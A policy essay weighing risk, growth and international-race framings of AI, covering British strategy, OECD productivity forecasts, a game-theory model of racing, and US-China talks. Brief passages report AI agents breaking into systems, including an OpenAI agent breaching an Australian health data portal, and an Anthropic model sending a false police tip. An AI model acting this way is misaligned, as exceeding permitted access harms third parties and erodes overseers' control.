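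Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave one of the more alarming estimates in September 2026, when he wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. According to the British radio station Gaydio, he also wrote that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI builds smarter versions of itself.

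Hubinger's 10 per cent, spread evenly, would be about 5 per cent over five years. On the Cabinet Office's grid, that likelihood is at the bottom of the band in which officials place a future pandemic, and the impact would be far beyond the top of the scale. But his figure is a personal judgement, and he did not publish a calculation that others could check. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away would put the number close to zero without disputing anything that happened in 2026.

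| Who | What they were judging | Their view |
|---|---|---|
| 25 AI experts (2025 survey) | Whether automated AI research *could* cause an intelligence explosion | 23 said yes |
| 21 interviewees (The Attack Surface) | Whether current trends will lead to AI that matches human AI researchers | 12 expected it |
| Naam | Whether the present feedback loop sustains itself | No; five to ten times too weak |
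| AISI's directors | Whether capability could outrun oversight on the current course | They believe so, but are highly uncertain |
| Hubinger | Whether AI will kill all humans within ten years | More than 10% |

Most of these views are compatible. A person could believe that automation might set off an intelligence explosion, that the feedback loop is far too weak now to cause one, and that it might strengthen before oversight catches up. The expert samples are also small, and people who agree to an interview about runaway AI may take the idea more seriously than their colleagues.

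In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that it is hard to predict exactly how much automated research will accelerate progress.

### The evidence dilemma

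The employees' request is one answer to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the large group of experts who wrote the report for governments. The dilemma is that a government that acts early may spend money and hold back useful products to prevent something that was never going to happen, while a government that waits for proof may not get it until a disaster happens.

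Peter Kyle leaned towards taking action when he was Britain's technology secretary. His *Letter AI Security Institute* cites the 2025 edition of Bengio's report for the possibility that risks will come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He wrote that the government did not yet know the full extent of these risks but could not ignore them.

A minister does not need an exact probability to make this choice. Suppose a precaution costs £100 million and would prevent a tenth of the damage from a £100 billion event. It would save £10 billion if the event happened, so it is worth buying if the chance of the event is above 1 per cent. Someone who puts the chance at 3 per cent and someone who puts it at 30 per cent can therefore support the same policy. This calculation does not help when the precaution is expensive, such as a halt to AI development, or when nobody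 knows whether it would work.

Waiting has some value, because a year of better data might show that the precaution is unnecessary. That value falls if the technology is moving quickly and a mistake cannot be undone. It also falls if waiting produces no data, which is a real possibility while companies choose what to report about their own automation.

Fist and colleagues therefore recommend measures that have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. For example, companies could be required to tell the government how much of their research AI does. This would cause very little delay and would supply the evidence whose absence causes much of the dispute. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, suggests agreeing in advance on what would count as a warning. Its *Q&A* describes a scheme with five levels of severity,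 meant to help policymakers see when to pause and intervene. Such a scheme would at least make it harder to explain away incidents afterwards.

Anthropic took a small precaution of its own on 30 November 2026. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and announced that, after training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model to improve its successors. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles over a period about ten times as long as that wait.

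## AI as a source of growth

Anthropic's six-week delay has a drawback as well as a benefit. If its next model would help a laboratory find a new drug, patients will get that drug six weeks later. People who favour the growth framing want governments to count such losses before they ask developers to wait.

### The case for moving quickly

Suppose an AI system for reading medical scans would save 500 lives a year. Testing it for two more years would lead to 1,000 more deaths, unless the testers found a fault that would have killed more people than that. The victims of a faulty system would be in the newspapers, but nobody could name the patients who died because of the delay. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to wait too long.

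Delay could cost a country even more if AI is a general-purpose technology, one that changes most industries as electricity and computers did. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff paper by Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026), cites studies of advanced economies that attribute 30 to 50 per cent of the growth in labour productivity (output per hour worked) in the 1990s and early 2000s to computers and the internet. The United States gained faster than Europe, partly because its banks, shops and other service firms used computers more effectively.

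Small differences in growth add up. If two countries start equally rich and one grows by 2 per cent a year while the other grows by 1 per cent, the first is about a third richer after thirty years.

A country that adopts AI late need not fall decades behind, because it can buy a cheaper and better version of the technology. Bellon and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of using AI models has been falling by about 90 per cent a year. A country cannot so easily buy experienced staff or firms that have already reorganised their work. The warning about falling behind is therefore more convincing for skills than for owning the latest model.

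Early rules can also protect market leaders. If a rule costs every developer £5 million a year, that is 0.05 per cent of sales for a company that sells £10 billion a year, but half of sales for a start-up that sells £10 million. In 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which regulators end up serving the firms they oversee, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The committee thought the government had focused too much on a narrow view of AI safety, but it still wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. A rule that covered only frontier AI developers would spare nearly every start-up.

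Rules may also fit a new technology badly. Bellon and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps a hospital recruit staff. Employment, data protection, equality and clinical rules can all apply to it, and no single regulator is responsible for deciding whether the hospital may use it. Cautious hospitals hold back from using such systems, so regulators have less experience to draw on when writing better rules. The problem here is unclear rules, many of them older than the technology, and a new law could make them clearer.

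### Britain's action plan

Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chairs a public research agency, applied the growth framing to Britain in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). The government accepted all 50 of his recommendations on the day it published the plan.

*The UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, summarised the government's view as "a real risk that the UK will fall behind" in developing AI. When Kyle (2025) presented the AI Opportunities Action Plan to Parliament as technology secretary, he linked it to the government's promises of good jobs, more money in working people's pockets and better healthcare and education.

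Clifford wanted the government to invest in the foundations of AI, to "push hard" on adoption across the economy, and to make Britain "an AI maker, not an AI taker", according to A&O Shearman's *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan*. These goals imply that he took the causes to be too little computing power and other infrastructure, slow adoption of AI by firms and public services, and dependence on technology that others make.

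Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* lists the four principles of the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Britain should be on the side of innovators in everything it does, and the government should be a good customer for AI, attract capital and talent, and build on existing strengths. The plan's last recommendation was to create a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to increase the country's stake in frontier AI. Clifford wrote that the government must be ready to "absorb some risk", according to Computer Weekly's *The AI Opportunities Action Plan is recommended reading*. He rejected "business as usual", whereas the risk framing treats moving too soon as reckless.

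The evidence supports the worry about being an "AI taker" better than the worry about slow adoption. Britain was only slightly behind on adoption in the surveys that Bellon and colleagues compared. In mid-2025, 34 per cent of British businesses used AI, compared with 36 per cent in the United States and an average of 37 per cent in the European Union (EU). But Britain depended heavily on American companies for computing power and leading models, and British AI firms raised only 40 per cent of their venture capital at home in 2024.

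By early 2026 the government reported that it had carried out 38 of the 50 actions. Bellon and colleagues thought the strategy covered the right areas but wanted more emphasis on clear rules and specialist skills. The government was paying for short introductory courses, which may not produce the engineers that firms lack, and it had stopped funding master's-level apprenticeships for people aged 22 and over. Energy was another obstacle, as Britain has the highest electricity prices in the G7. OpenAI cited energy costs and regulation when it paused a British data-centre project.

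In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, judged in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the government had focused on the growth benefits of AI, although it had also taken important steps on some risks, especially those to national security.

### Growth in other countries' strategies

Poorer countries have a stronger reason to hurry. In 2026, Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI." *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of how African governments present AI, quotes him at the start.

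The researchers collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, along with AI strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the Union. They read every document in full and graded it by hand for tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety, in which they included ethics and regulation as well as danger.

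All 14 strategies got the highest grade for development, but only Nigeria's and Morocco's got it for safety. Six others fell in the middle on safety, and six got the lowest grade. In the speeches, four governments, including Ethiopia's, promoted development and gave little attention to risk. Kenya, South Africa, Morocco and the African Union focused more on governance, and Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda tried to balance the two.

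Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments pay comparatively little attention to AI safety. This seems slightly overstated, since they graded eight of the 14 strategies at least "medium". The high scores for development are unsurprising, because governments usually write such strategies to promote AI. The kinds of risk mentioned are more informative, because governments that discussed danger focused mostly on disinformation, privacy, bias, cyber security and lost jobs, and said little about concentrated power or frontier AI.

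One explanation is that safety is a luxury for a government that cannot yet supply reliable electricity. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this but argue that some of the harm has already happened. During Kenya's 2022 election, for example, altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped spread ethnic tension. They also cite research showing that large technology companies influence governments' priorities.

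Growth is less clearly the leading theme in a worldwide sample. In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest national AI strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They then grouped countries with similar scores.

| Group | What the strategies emphasise | Some members |
|---|---|---|
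| Growth-oriented | Growth and delivery, with climate and data | United States, Britain, Denmark, Italy, Brazil, Ethiopia |
| Balanced, ethics and regulation | A mix that leans towards ethics and rules | France, Germany, Canada, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Balanced, economic and public | The economy and public services | China, India, Japan, Estonia, Singapore |
| Low-salience | Little on any of the eight themes | Finland, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

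The groups of countries do not match the three models that commentators often describe: an American one built on innovation, a European one built on regulation and a Chinese one led by the state. Denmark and Italy are in the same group as the United States, Germany is with Saudi Arabia, and India and Japan are with China. The largest group leans towards ethics and regulation, so although most governments want growth from AI, many do not put it first.

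The result depends on which document represents a country. Antoine and Chalmers used America's 2025 action plan and noted that the country's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put it elsewhere on the map. Their eight themes also leave out national security and catastrophic harm. A government that feared losing control of AI and one that feared biased hiring could both score highly on regulation, so the groups cannot show how many governments treat AI as a long-term danger.

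### From faster tasks to higher output

The forecast that British politicians quote most comes from economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, multiply three numbers:

productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks AI can speed up × share of firms that adopt it

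In the three most precise experiments, AI raised productivity by an average of 30 per cent. If AI could speed up 40 per cent of a country's tasks by that much and half its firms adopted it, productivity would rise by 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 6 per cent.

Filippucci and colleagues estimate that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to Britain's labour productivity growth over ten years. For the lower figure, they assume that AI spreads as slowly as electricity did and can do only what language models could do in 2023. For the upper figure, they assume that it spreads as fast as mobile phones did and that developers build more software on top of those 2023 models. Britain had no comparable figure for regular AI use in firms' core work, so they estimated it from the country's infrastructure, skills and mix of industries.

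Adoption so far fits a fairly optimistic forecast. The share of British businesses using AI nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025. In the United States, the share rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both published in August 2026. At that pace, the US share would pass 60 per cent, the top of the OECD range for 2034, in a little over six years.

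However, a firm that sometimes drafts an email with AI may report in a survey that it uses the technology, and Filippucci and colleagues tried to exclude that kind of use. Survey design also makes a large difference. The mid-2025 survey put American adoption at 36 per cent, much higher than the Census figure a year later.

The 30 per cent gain per task in the OECD formula is harder to defend, because experiments that time a single task may overstate what a whole firm gains. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. At the upper figure, each release took more than twice as much coding as before. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people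 to use it, and single-task experiments don't measure that work.

Evidence from companies is similar. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that among firms with over $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling up their use of AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings, however small, stayed at 37 per cent.

Company earnings are an imperfect test of AI's economic benefits, because competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers, who then gain from lower prices while profits stay the same. The gains may also come late, as they did with electricity. Flat earnings therefore do not rule out gains from AI, but earnings would also be flat if the gains never came, so they do not support the optimistic forecast either.

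### Jobs for young workers

Higher productivity can mean more output from the same number of workers or the same output from fewer. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, did not find that AI was displacing workers in general. They did find that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

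This pattern makes sense if AI replaces what beginners do. A junior programmer writes simple code and a trainee lawyer summarises documents, and language models do both well. Experienced colleagues know the clients and which shortcuts will cause trouble later, and firms find that knowledge harder to automate.

Other causes could produce a similar gap. Technology companies do much of the work most exposed to AI, and many hired heavily during the pandemic, then cut back as interest rates rose. Firms that want to save money without redundancies often stop recruiting, which hurts young people first. Managers may also have frozen junior posts because they expect AI to do the work soon, in which case the jobs disappear before productivity rises.

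Comparing jobs within a single company helps separate these causes. If a firm hires fewer young programmers but as many young salespeople as before, high interest rates are a poor explanation. A cut in programming jobs at every age would suggest weak demand for software, while a cut only among beginners would better fit the AI explanation.

The finding gives some support to both the growth and the risk framings. It suggests that AI can do paid work, which the growth forecasts require, and it resembles the first step in the chain British officials describe from automation to lost tax revenue. According to Bellon and colleagues, nearly two-thirds of British workers are in occupations exposed to AI, but in more than half of those jobs AI is more likely to assist people than to replace them. Research using the same economic model suggests that wages will rise overall but many displaced workers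 will earn less.

Fewer junior jobs could eventually reduce growth too. Bellon and colleagues identify a shortage of specialists as one of the two most pressing constraints on AI in Britain. A firm that stops hiring beginners saves money this year, but if every firm does so, there will be fewer experienced people to hire in ten years.

### Where the £400 billion comes from

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, makes the most direct case that safety and growth go together. The committee says that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and that Britain will get the full benefit only if people trust the technology. It lists ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to inspect a model or stop its release.

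The committee took the OECD range and applied it to the current size of the economy. Its figures imply an annual output of about £2.9 trillion. If AI adds a share *g* to growth each year, the extra output after ten years is:

£2.9 trillion × ((1 + *g*)¹⁰ − 1)

| Added growth per year | Extra output in the first year | Extra annual output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | about £12 billion | about £120 billion |
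| 1.3 points | £38 billion | about £400 billion |

The £400 billion is the top of the range, as "up to" indicates. The OECD scenarios behind that range differ in adoption and software but not in the strength of safeguards. The calculation also treats higher output per hour as higher total output, which holds only if people work as many hours as before.

*The UK's £1 trillion AI opportunity methodology*, by the consulting firm BCG, puts the gains at £400 billion to £1 trillion in total over the decade. The committee's £400 billion, by contrast, is the extra output in a single year at the end of the decade. Adding up the extra output from every year on the committee's top path would give about £2.2 trillion.

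### Whether safeguards cost growth

The committee argues that safeguards increase trust, trust increases adoption, and adoption increases output. The OECD work supports the third claim. The committee makes the first two where it introduces the £400 billion figure, but cites no evidence for them there. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports the committee's view that protections would give small firms in particular the confidence to adopt AI.

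This is plausible. When Britain's statistics office asked firms what delayed their use of AI, the obstacles included lack of trust, along with skills, cost, technical problems, concerns about regulation and not knowing what to use AI for. But a firm that distrusts AI because chatbots invent facts may not care whether a regulator can halt the training of a frontier model.

The EU has a detailed AI law, while Britain and the United States have relied mainly on existing rules, yet AI adoption in mid-2025 was almost the same in all three. This is weak evidence that strict rules do little damage or that they build trust, because most of the EU's duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect.

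Bellon and colleagues come closest to providing an estimate. In their model, uncertainty about the rules holds back 20 per cent of potential AI adoption, and the government removes half of that uncertainty. Output after ten years is then 1.7 percentage points higher than without the reform, or about £50 billion a year at the economy's present size. They leave the other half in place because it reflects real safety and accountability requirements, such as a doctor taking responsibility for a clinical decision. They took the 20 per cent from the share of executives in a survey who reported significant regulatory limits, so the result depends on that assumption and does not confirm it.

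The IMF economists and the MPs partly want different things. Bellon and colleagues want clear answers for firms that use AI, such as on copyright and on who is liable when an AI system makes a mistake. Most of the committee's ten gaps concern the companies that develop AI. The two overlap on liability, and the claim that good rules help growth is strongest there.

Powers to delay a release are more likely to cost something. If safety checks delayed every benefit of AI by three months, Britain would lose a quarter of a year's gain each year, or about £3 billion at the bottom of the OECD range and £9.5 billion at the top. This probably overstates how much of the £400 billion would be lost, because Filippucci and colleagues based their forecast on language models from 2023 and software built around them, which firms could keep adopting while testers examined the next frontier model. But the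 delay would also postpone any gains from future models, which the forecast leaves out.

Britain would lose more if developers responded to its strict rules by keeping their models out of the country. Bellon and colleagues modelled a related case in which foreign AI becomes 25 per cent more expensive to adopt, for example because of export restrictions. After five years, the gain in output falls from 3.3 per cent to 0.5 per cent, a loss of about £82 billion a year. A less capable British alternative would recover roughly half of that loss. They did not model safety rules, and a developer that left would give up a rich market. Still, a loss of this size could lead a British minister to prefer rules that several countries adopt together.

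Safeguards could also pay for themselves by preventing damage, even if they did not increase trust. A measure that removed a 1 per cent yearly chance of a £500 billion disaster would save £5 billion a year on average, which is within the range of what a three-month delay might cost. The growth forecasts do not include such losses. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI could change many things for the better "if the guardrails are there", then warned of significant harm. That warning puts him closer to this argument than to the committee's.

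## AI as a race between states

A minister can agree with Burnham that AI needs guardrails and still refuse to slow down because they expect a rival state to carry on without guardrails. This is the race framing in its most careful form, which holds that AI is dangerous but would be more dangerous in a rival's hands, so one's own side must develop it first.

Jay Clayton, the American director of national intelligence, said that "the risk of not being first is high" when President Donald Trump chose him to lead a new task force on AI in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He argued that coming second would increase AI's dangers, including ones that nobody has identified yet, and that coming first would make them easier to deal with.

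Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Someone who believes the warnings are a hoax has no safety reason to slow down, whatever China does. Officials who disagree completely about how dangerous AI is can therefore support the same policy.

### American policy since 2025

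*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025, opens by describing "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and comparing it to the space race. It argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The comparison is imperfect, because the space race had a clear end point in the Moon landing and the loser did not have to live with what the winner had built.

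The plan also covers some of the dangers, with sections on biosecurity and on testing frontier models for national security risks. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary in a database of AI policies, also lists research on interpretability, which means working out why a model behaves as it does. But the summary begins with the removal of regulations.

The Institute for Security and Technology noted a tension between the plan's aims of protecting American AI, investing in ways to control it and promoting open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a Chinese company can download them as easily as an American one, and the developer cannot take them back.

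By June 2026 the administration was moving more cautiously. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes an executive order that lets the National Security Agency decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily submit those models for government review before release.

Trump rejected international control of AI at the United Nations in September. On 29 September he signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, including systems far less capable than people.) The companies promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems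 in unintended ways", as several of their agents had done over the summer. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering making the accord legally binding.

Five days later Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, and said it would ensure that America continues to lead the world in the technology. Its first meeting, on 15 October, dealt mostly with risks. Members agreed to address cyber security, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", NDTV reported, and to commission a report on these risks from the president's council of science advisers. They also planned a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. They did not discuss new laws or rules.

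Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Yet officials told the Wall Street Journal that industry would remain the main manager of the risks. The commissioned report may not be very independent, since David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the council of science advisers, also takes part in the task force.

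Several steps have followed:

- In mid-October three federal agencies published guidance on handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.
- On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate prosecutions and lawsuits involving AI. Its founding memorandum also asks for advice on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).
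- On 3 December officials and the accord's signatories set dates. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. It will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the January date.

The dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord has no penalties. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but the law punishes false accounts. The task force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the January deadline, so unless it extends its work, it will have little time to see whether the controls have any effect.

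The American government is thus studying nearly the same dangers that worry British officials. The race framing has more influence on how officials respond to those dangers than on which ones they study. Trump has rejected calls for more regulation because he believes it would hold America back against China, and that objection applies to almost any rule that slows developers down.

### The race as a game

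A simple game shows when this reasoning works. Two states each decide whether to hold back on AI or race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3 (the numbers are illustrative, and higher is better). A state that races alone gains an advantage worth 1, while the one left behind loses 2. If both race, neither gains an advantage, and each gets 2.

Racing also makes a disaster more likely, and both states would suffer from it. Let *x* be the expected loss that each racing state adds for everyone. One state's results are then:

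| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 1 − *x* |
| **Race** | 4 − *x* | 2 − 2*x* |

If the rival holds back, racing is better when 4 − *x* is more than 3, or when *x* is below 1. If the rival races, racing is better when 2 − 2*x* is more than 1 − *x*, which is also when *x* is below 1. A state should therefore race if *x* is below 1 and hold back if *x* is above 1, whatever its rival does.

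| | Both hold back | Race alone | Left behind | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *x* = 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Much of the dispute between the race and risk framings is therefore about the size of *x*, and small differences in estimated risk can change which side someone takes. Suppose each state would lose 50 on this scale in a catastrophe. Someone who thinks each racing state adds a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe puts *x* at 0.5 and wants to race, while someone who thinks it adds 3 per cent puts *x* at 1.5 and wants to hold back. The evidence on loss of control is far too weak to distinguish 1 per cent from 3 per cent.

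Even when *x* is low, both states do better if both hold back than if both race. Two racing states get 1 each when *x* is 0.5, and would get 2 each if AI posed no danger, but they could have had 3 each by holding back. An official who thinks the danger is small should therefore still want an agreement to hold back, provided that the other side would keep it. Somebody has to enforce the agreement when *x* is below 1, because each side then does better by breaking it. Neither side gains by breaking it when *x* is above 1.

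The two governments may also estimate *x* differently. If Washington puts *x* at 0.5 and Beijing at 1.5, Washington races and Beijing holds back, even though Beijing knows it will fall behind. This gives each government a reason to distrust the other's warnings, since a state that persuades its rival to fear AI can race alone.

### What the game leaves out

The game does not include verification. An agreement that each side would like to break needs inspectors or some other way to catch cheating, and AI is hard to inspect from outside. A satellite can photograph a large data centre but cannot show whether the computers inside are training a new model or running an old one.

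Nor do states choose only once. Suppose *x* is 0.5 and both have agreed to hold back. A state that cheats gets 3.5 instead of 3 in that round, a gain of 0.5. If its rival answers by racing from then on, the cheat gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. If each round counts for a fraction *w* of the one before, the losses add up to:

2*w* + 2*w*² + 2*w*³ + … = 2*w* / (1 − *w*)

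This exceeds 0.5 whenever *w* is above 0.2. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile for a government unless it cares very little about the future or thinks it can avoid detection for a long time.

Repetition no longer encourages cooperation if one round could decide the race. A government that expects the first country with self-improving AI to gain a permanent lead has little reason to fear later retaliation. But many people think self-improving AI carries the greatest risk of losing control, so a government that expects it may also have to raise its estimate of *x*.

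Describing AI as a race between two states also leaves out other countries. Two states cannot end the danger by holding back if a third carries on, and countries outside the race still suffer from its accidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions one such case. Australia, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

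The game also treats the two states as equals, but an agreement to hold back would preserve America's lead. If the agreement were worth 3.5 to the leader and 2.5 to the follower, the leader would be better off keeping it if *x* were above 0.5, but the follower would be better off keeping it only if *x* were above 1.5. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes agreement harder.

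A leading state can also try to slow its rival without slowing itself. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

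### What the United States and China have agreed

Three days after the new chip rules, Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen for the third time that year, and they discussed how to make AI safer. At their first meeting, in Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments would start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In Washington in September, they added a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned the next exchange for November.

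The US and Chinese governments differed on what to call the technology. The White House named the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry kept its own term, artificial intelligence, and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

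The governments also describe the purpose of the talks differently. Bessent emphasizes specific dangers, such as agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun called the talks an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone and said the UN should play a central role in governing it, according to Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Washington can accept Bessent's list without giving any power to an international body, but Guo's version is hard to reconcile with what Trump told the UN.

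The accounts of Shenzhen differ in a similar way. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, with no mention of the military. Bessent's own wording also varied, from "any military decisions" at first to "major" actions and operations later. An AI system that picks a single target for a drone would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower and clearer agreement that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

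The incident channel is more practical, but much of it is unfinished. InfoCom reported that the White House, in its September announcement, gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would count or what each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules at home requiring companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

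American companies have been slow to report incidents. A security company executive writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that OpenAI told Australia about the breach 84 days after it happened. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. If a company did not know it had caused a crisis, a hotline between Washington and Beijing would be of little use.

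Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The exchange could matter more than the hotline. If American and Chinese testers found the same dangerous behaviour with the same methods, each government would have less reason to dismiss the other's warnings as a trick, and their estimates of *x* might move closer together.

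Neither government has said it will slow its AI development. The agreements are meant to make racing safer, which in the game means lowering *x* without changing either state's choice. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported more promises of cooperation on AI after Shenzhen, but no major breakthrough.

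### An unsafe rival or a self-made race

The best argument for racing is that a country that holds back leaves the important decisions to those that don't. The leader can influence technical standards, decide who gets access to its models, and find dangerous abilities before others have them. If the leader is careless, its mistakes affect everyone else. Bessent says that attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead.

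His claim about defence is only partly convincing. A better American model may help a hospital find its weaknesses sooner, but it does not stop attackers from using a Chinese one. A lead also makes the world safer only if the leader uses some of it for safety. A developer six months ahead can spend four months testing and still release first, but the lead adds no safety if the developer treats every month of testing as a month lost to China.

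It is also unclear which country is the unsafe rival. Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives development more weight than risk, but Chinese officials also warn about loss of control. Beijing might see the obvious danger as American companies whose agents broke into other organisations' computers while the US government relied on voluntary promises.

Critics argue that framing AI as a race between states can create that race. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that the Trump administration can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous because it treats American leadership in technology as a matter of national security. Chinese officials can use the same argument, and each government can then point to the other as proof that slowing down is dangerous.

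A small change to the game shows how this could happen. Suppose that being left behind by an unsafe rival lowers a state's payoff by a further 1, and that *x* is 1.5. If its rival races, a state now gets −1 by racing and −1.5 by holding back, so it races. If its rival holds back, it still gets 3 by holding back and only 2.5 by racing. Each state's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. Two governments that trust each other to hold back can get 3 each, but if both expect a race, they will race and get −1 each. In such a case, a president could help start a race by announcing that one is under way.

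The dispute over chips fits this pattern. The United States restricts sales so that China falls further behind. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while the country tries to build its own chips. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rules. Each government can easily defend its steps as a response to the other, but those steps also give the other a new reason to hurry.

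China would probably want its own advanced chips and models even if American presidents had never described AI as a race, because they are valuable to its economy and its army. American officials have also agreed to talks on AI safety while describing AI development as a race. The framing probably makes an existing rivalry worse, but nobody has measured by how much.

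## Why governments move from one framing to another

The American government has not always put winning the AI race first. In November 2023 it signed a declaration, alongside China and Britain, that AI might do catastrophic harm. Fifteen months later the American and British governments refused to sign a much milder statement in Paris. By November 2026 Britain's prime minister was calling for common safeguards, an idea the American president had dismissed.

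### From Bletchley to Manchester

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, came from the first AI summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park. The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the most capable models, either because people misuse them or because they do not follow human intentions. They asked for shared research, better safety tests and more openness from developers, but created no legal duties. The growth framing was already present in the declaration, which opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities". The signatories also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

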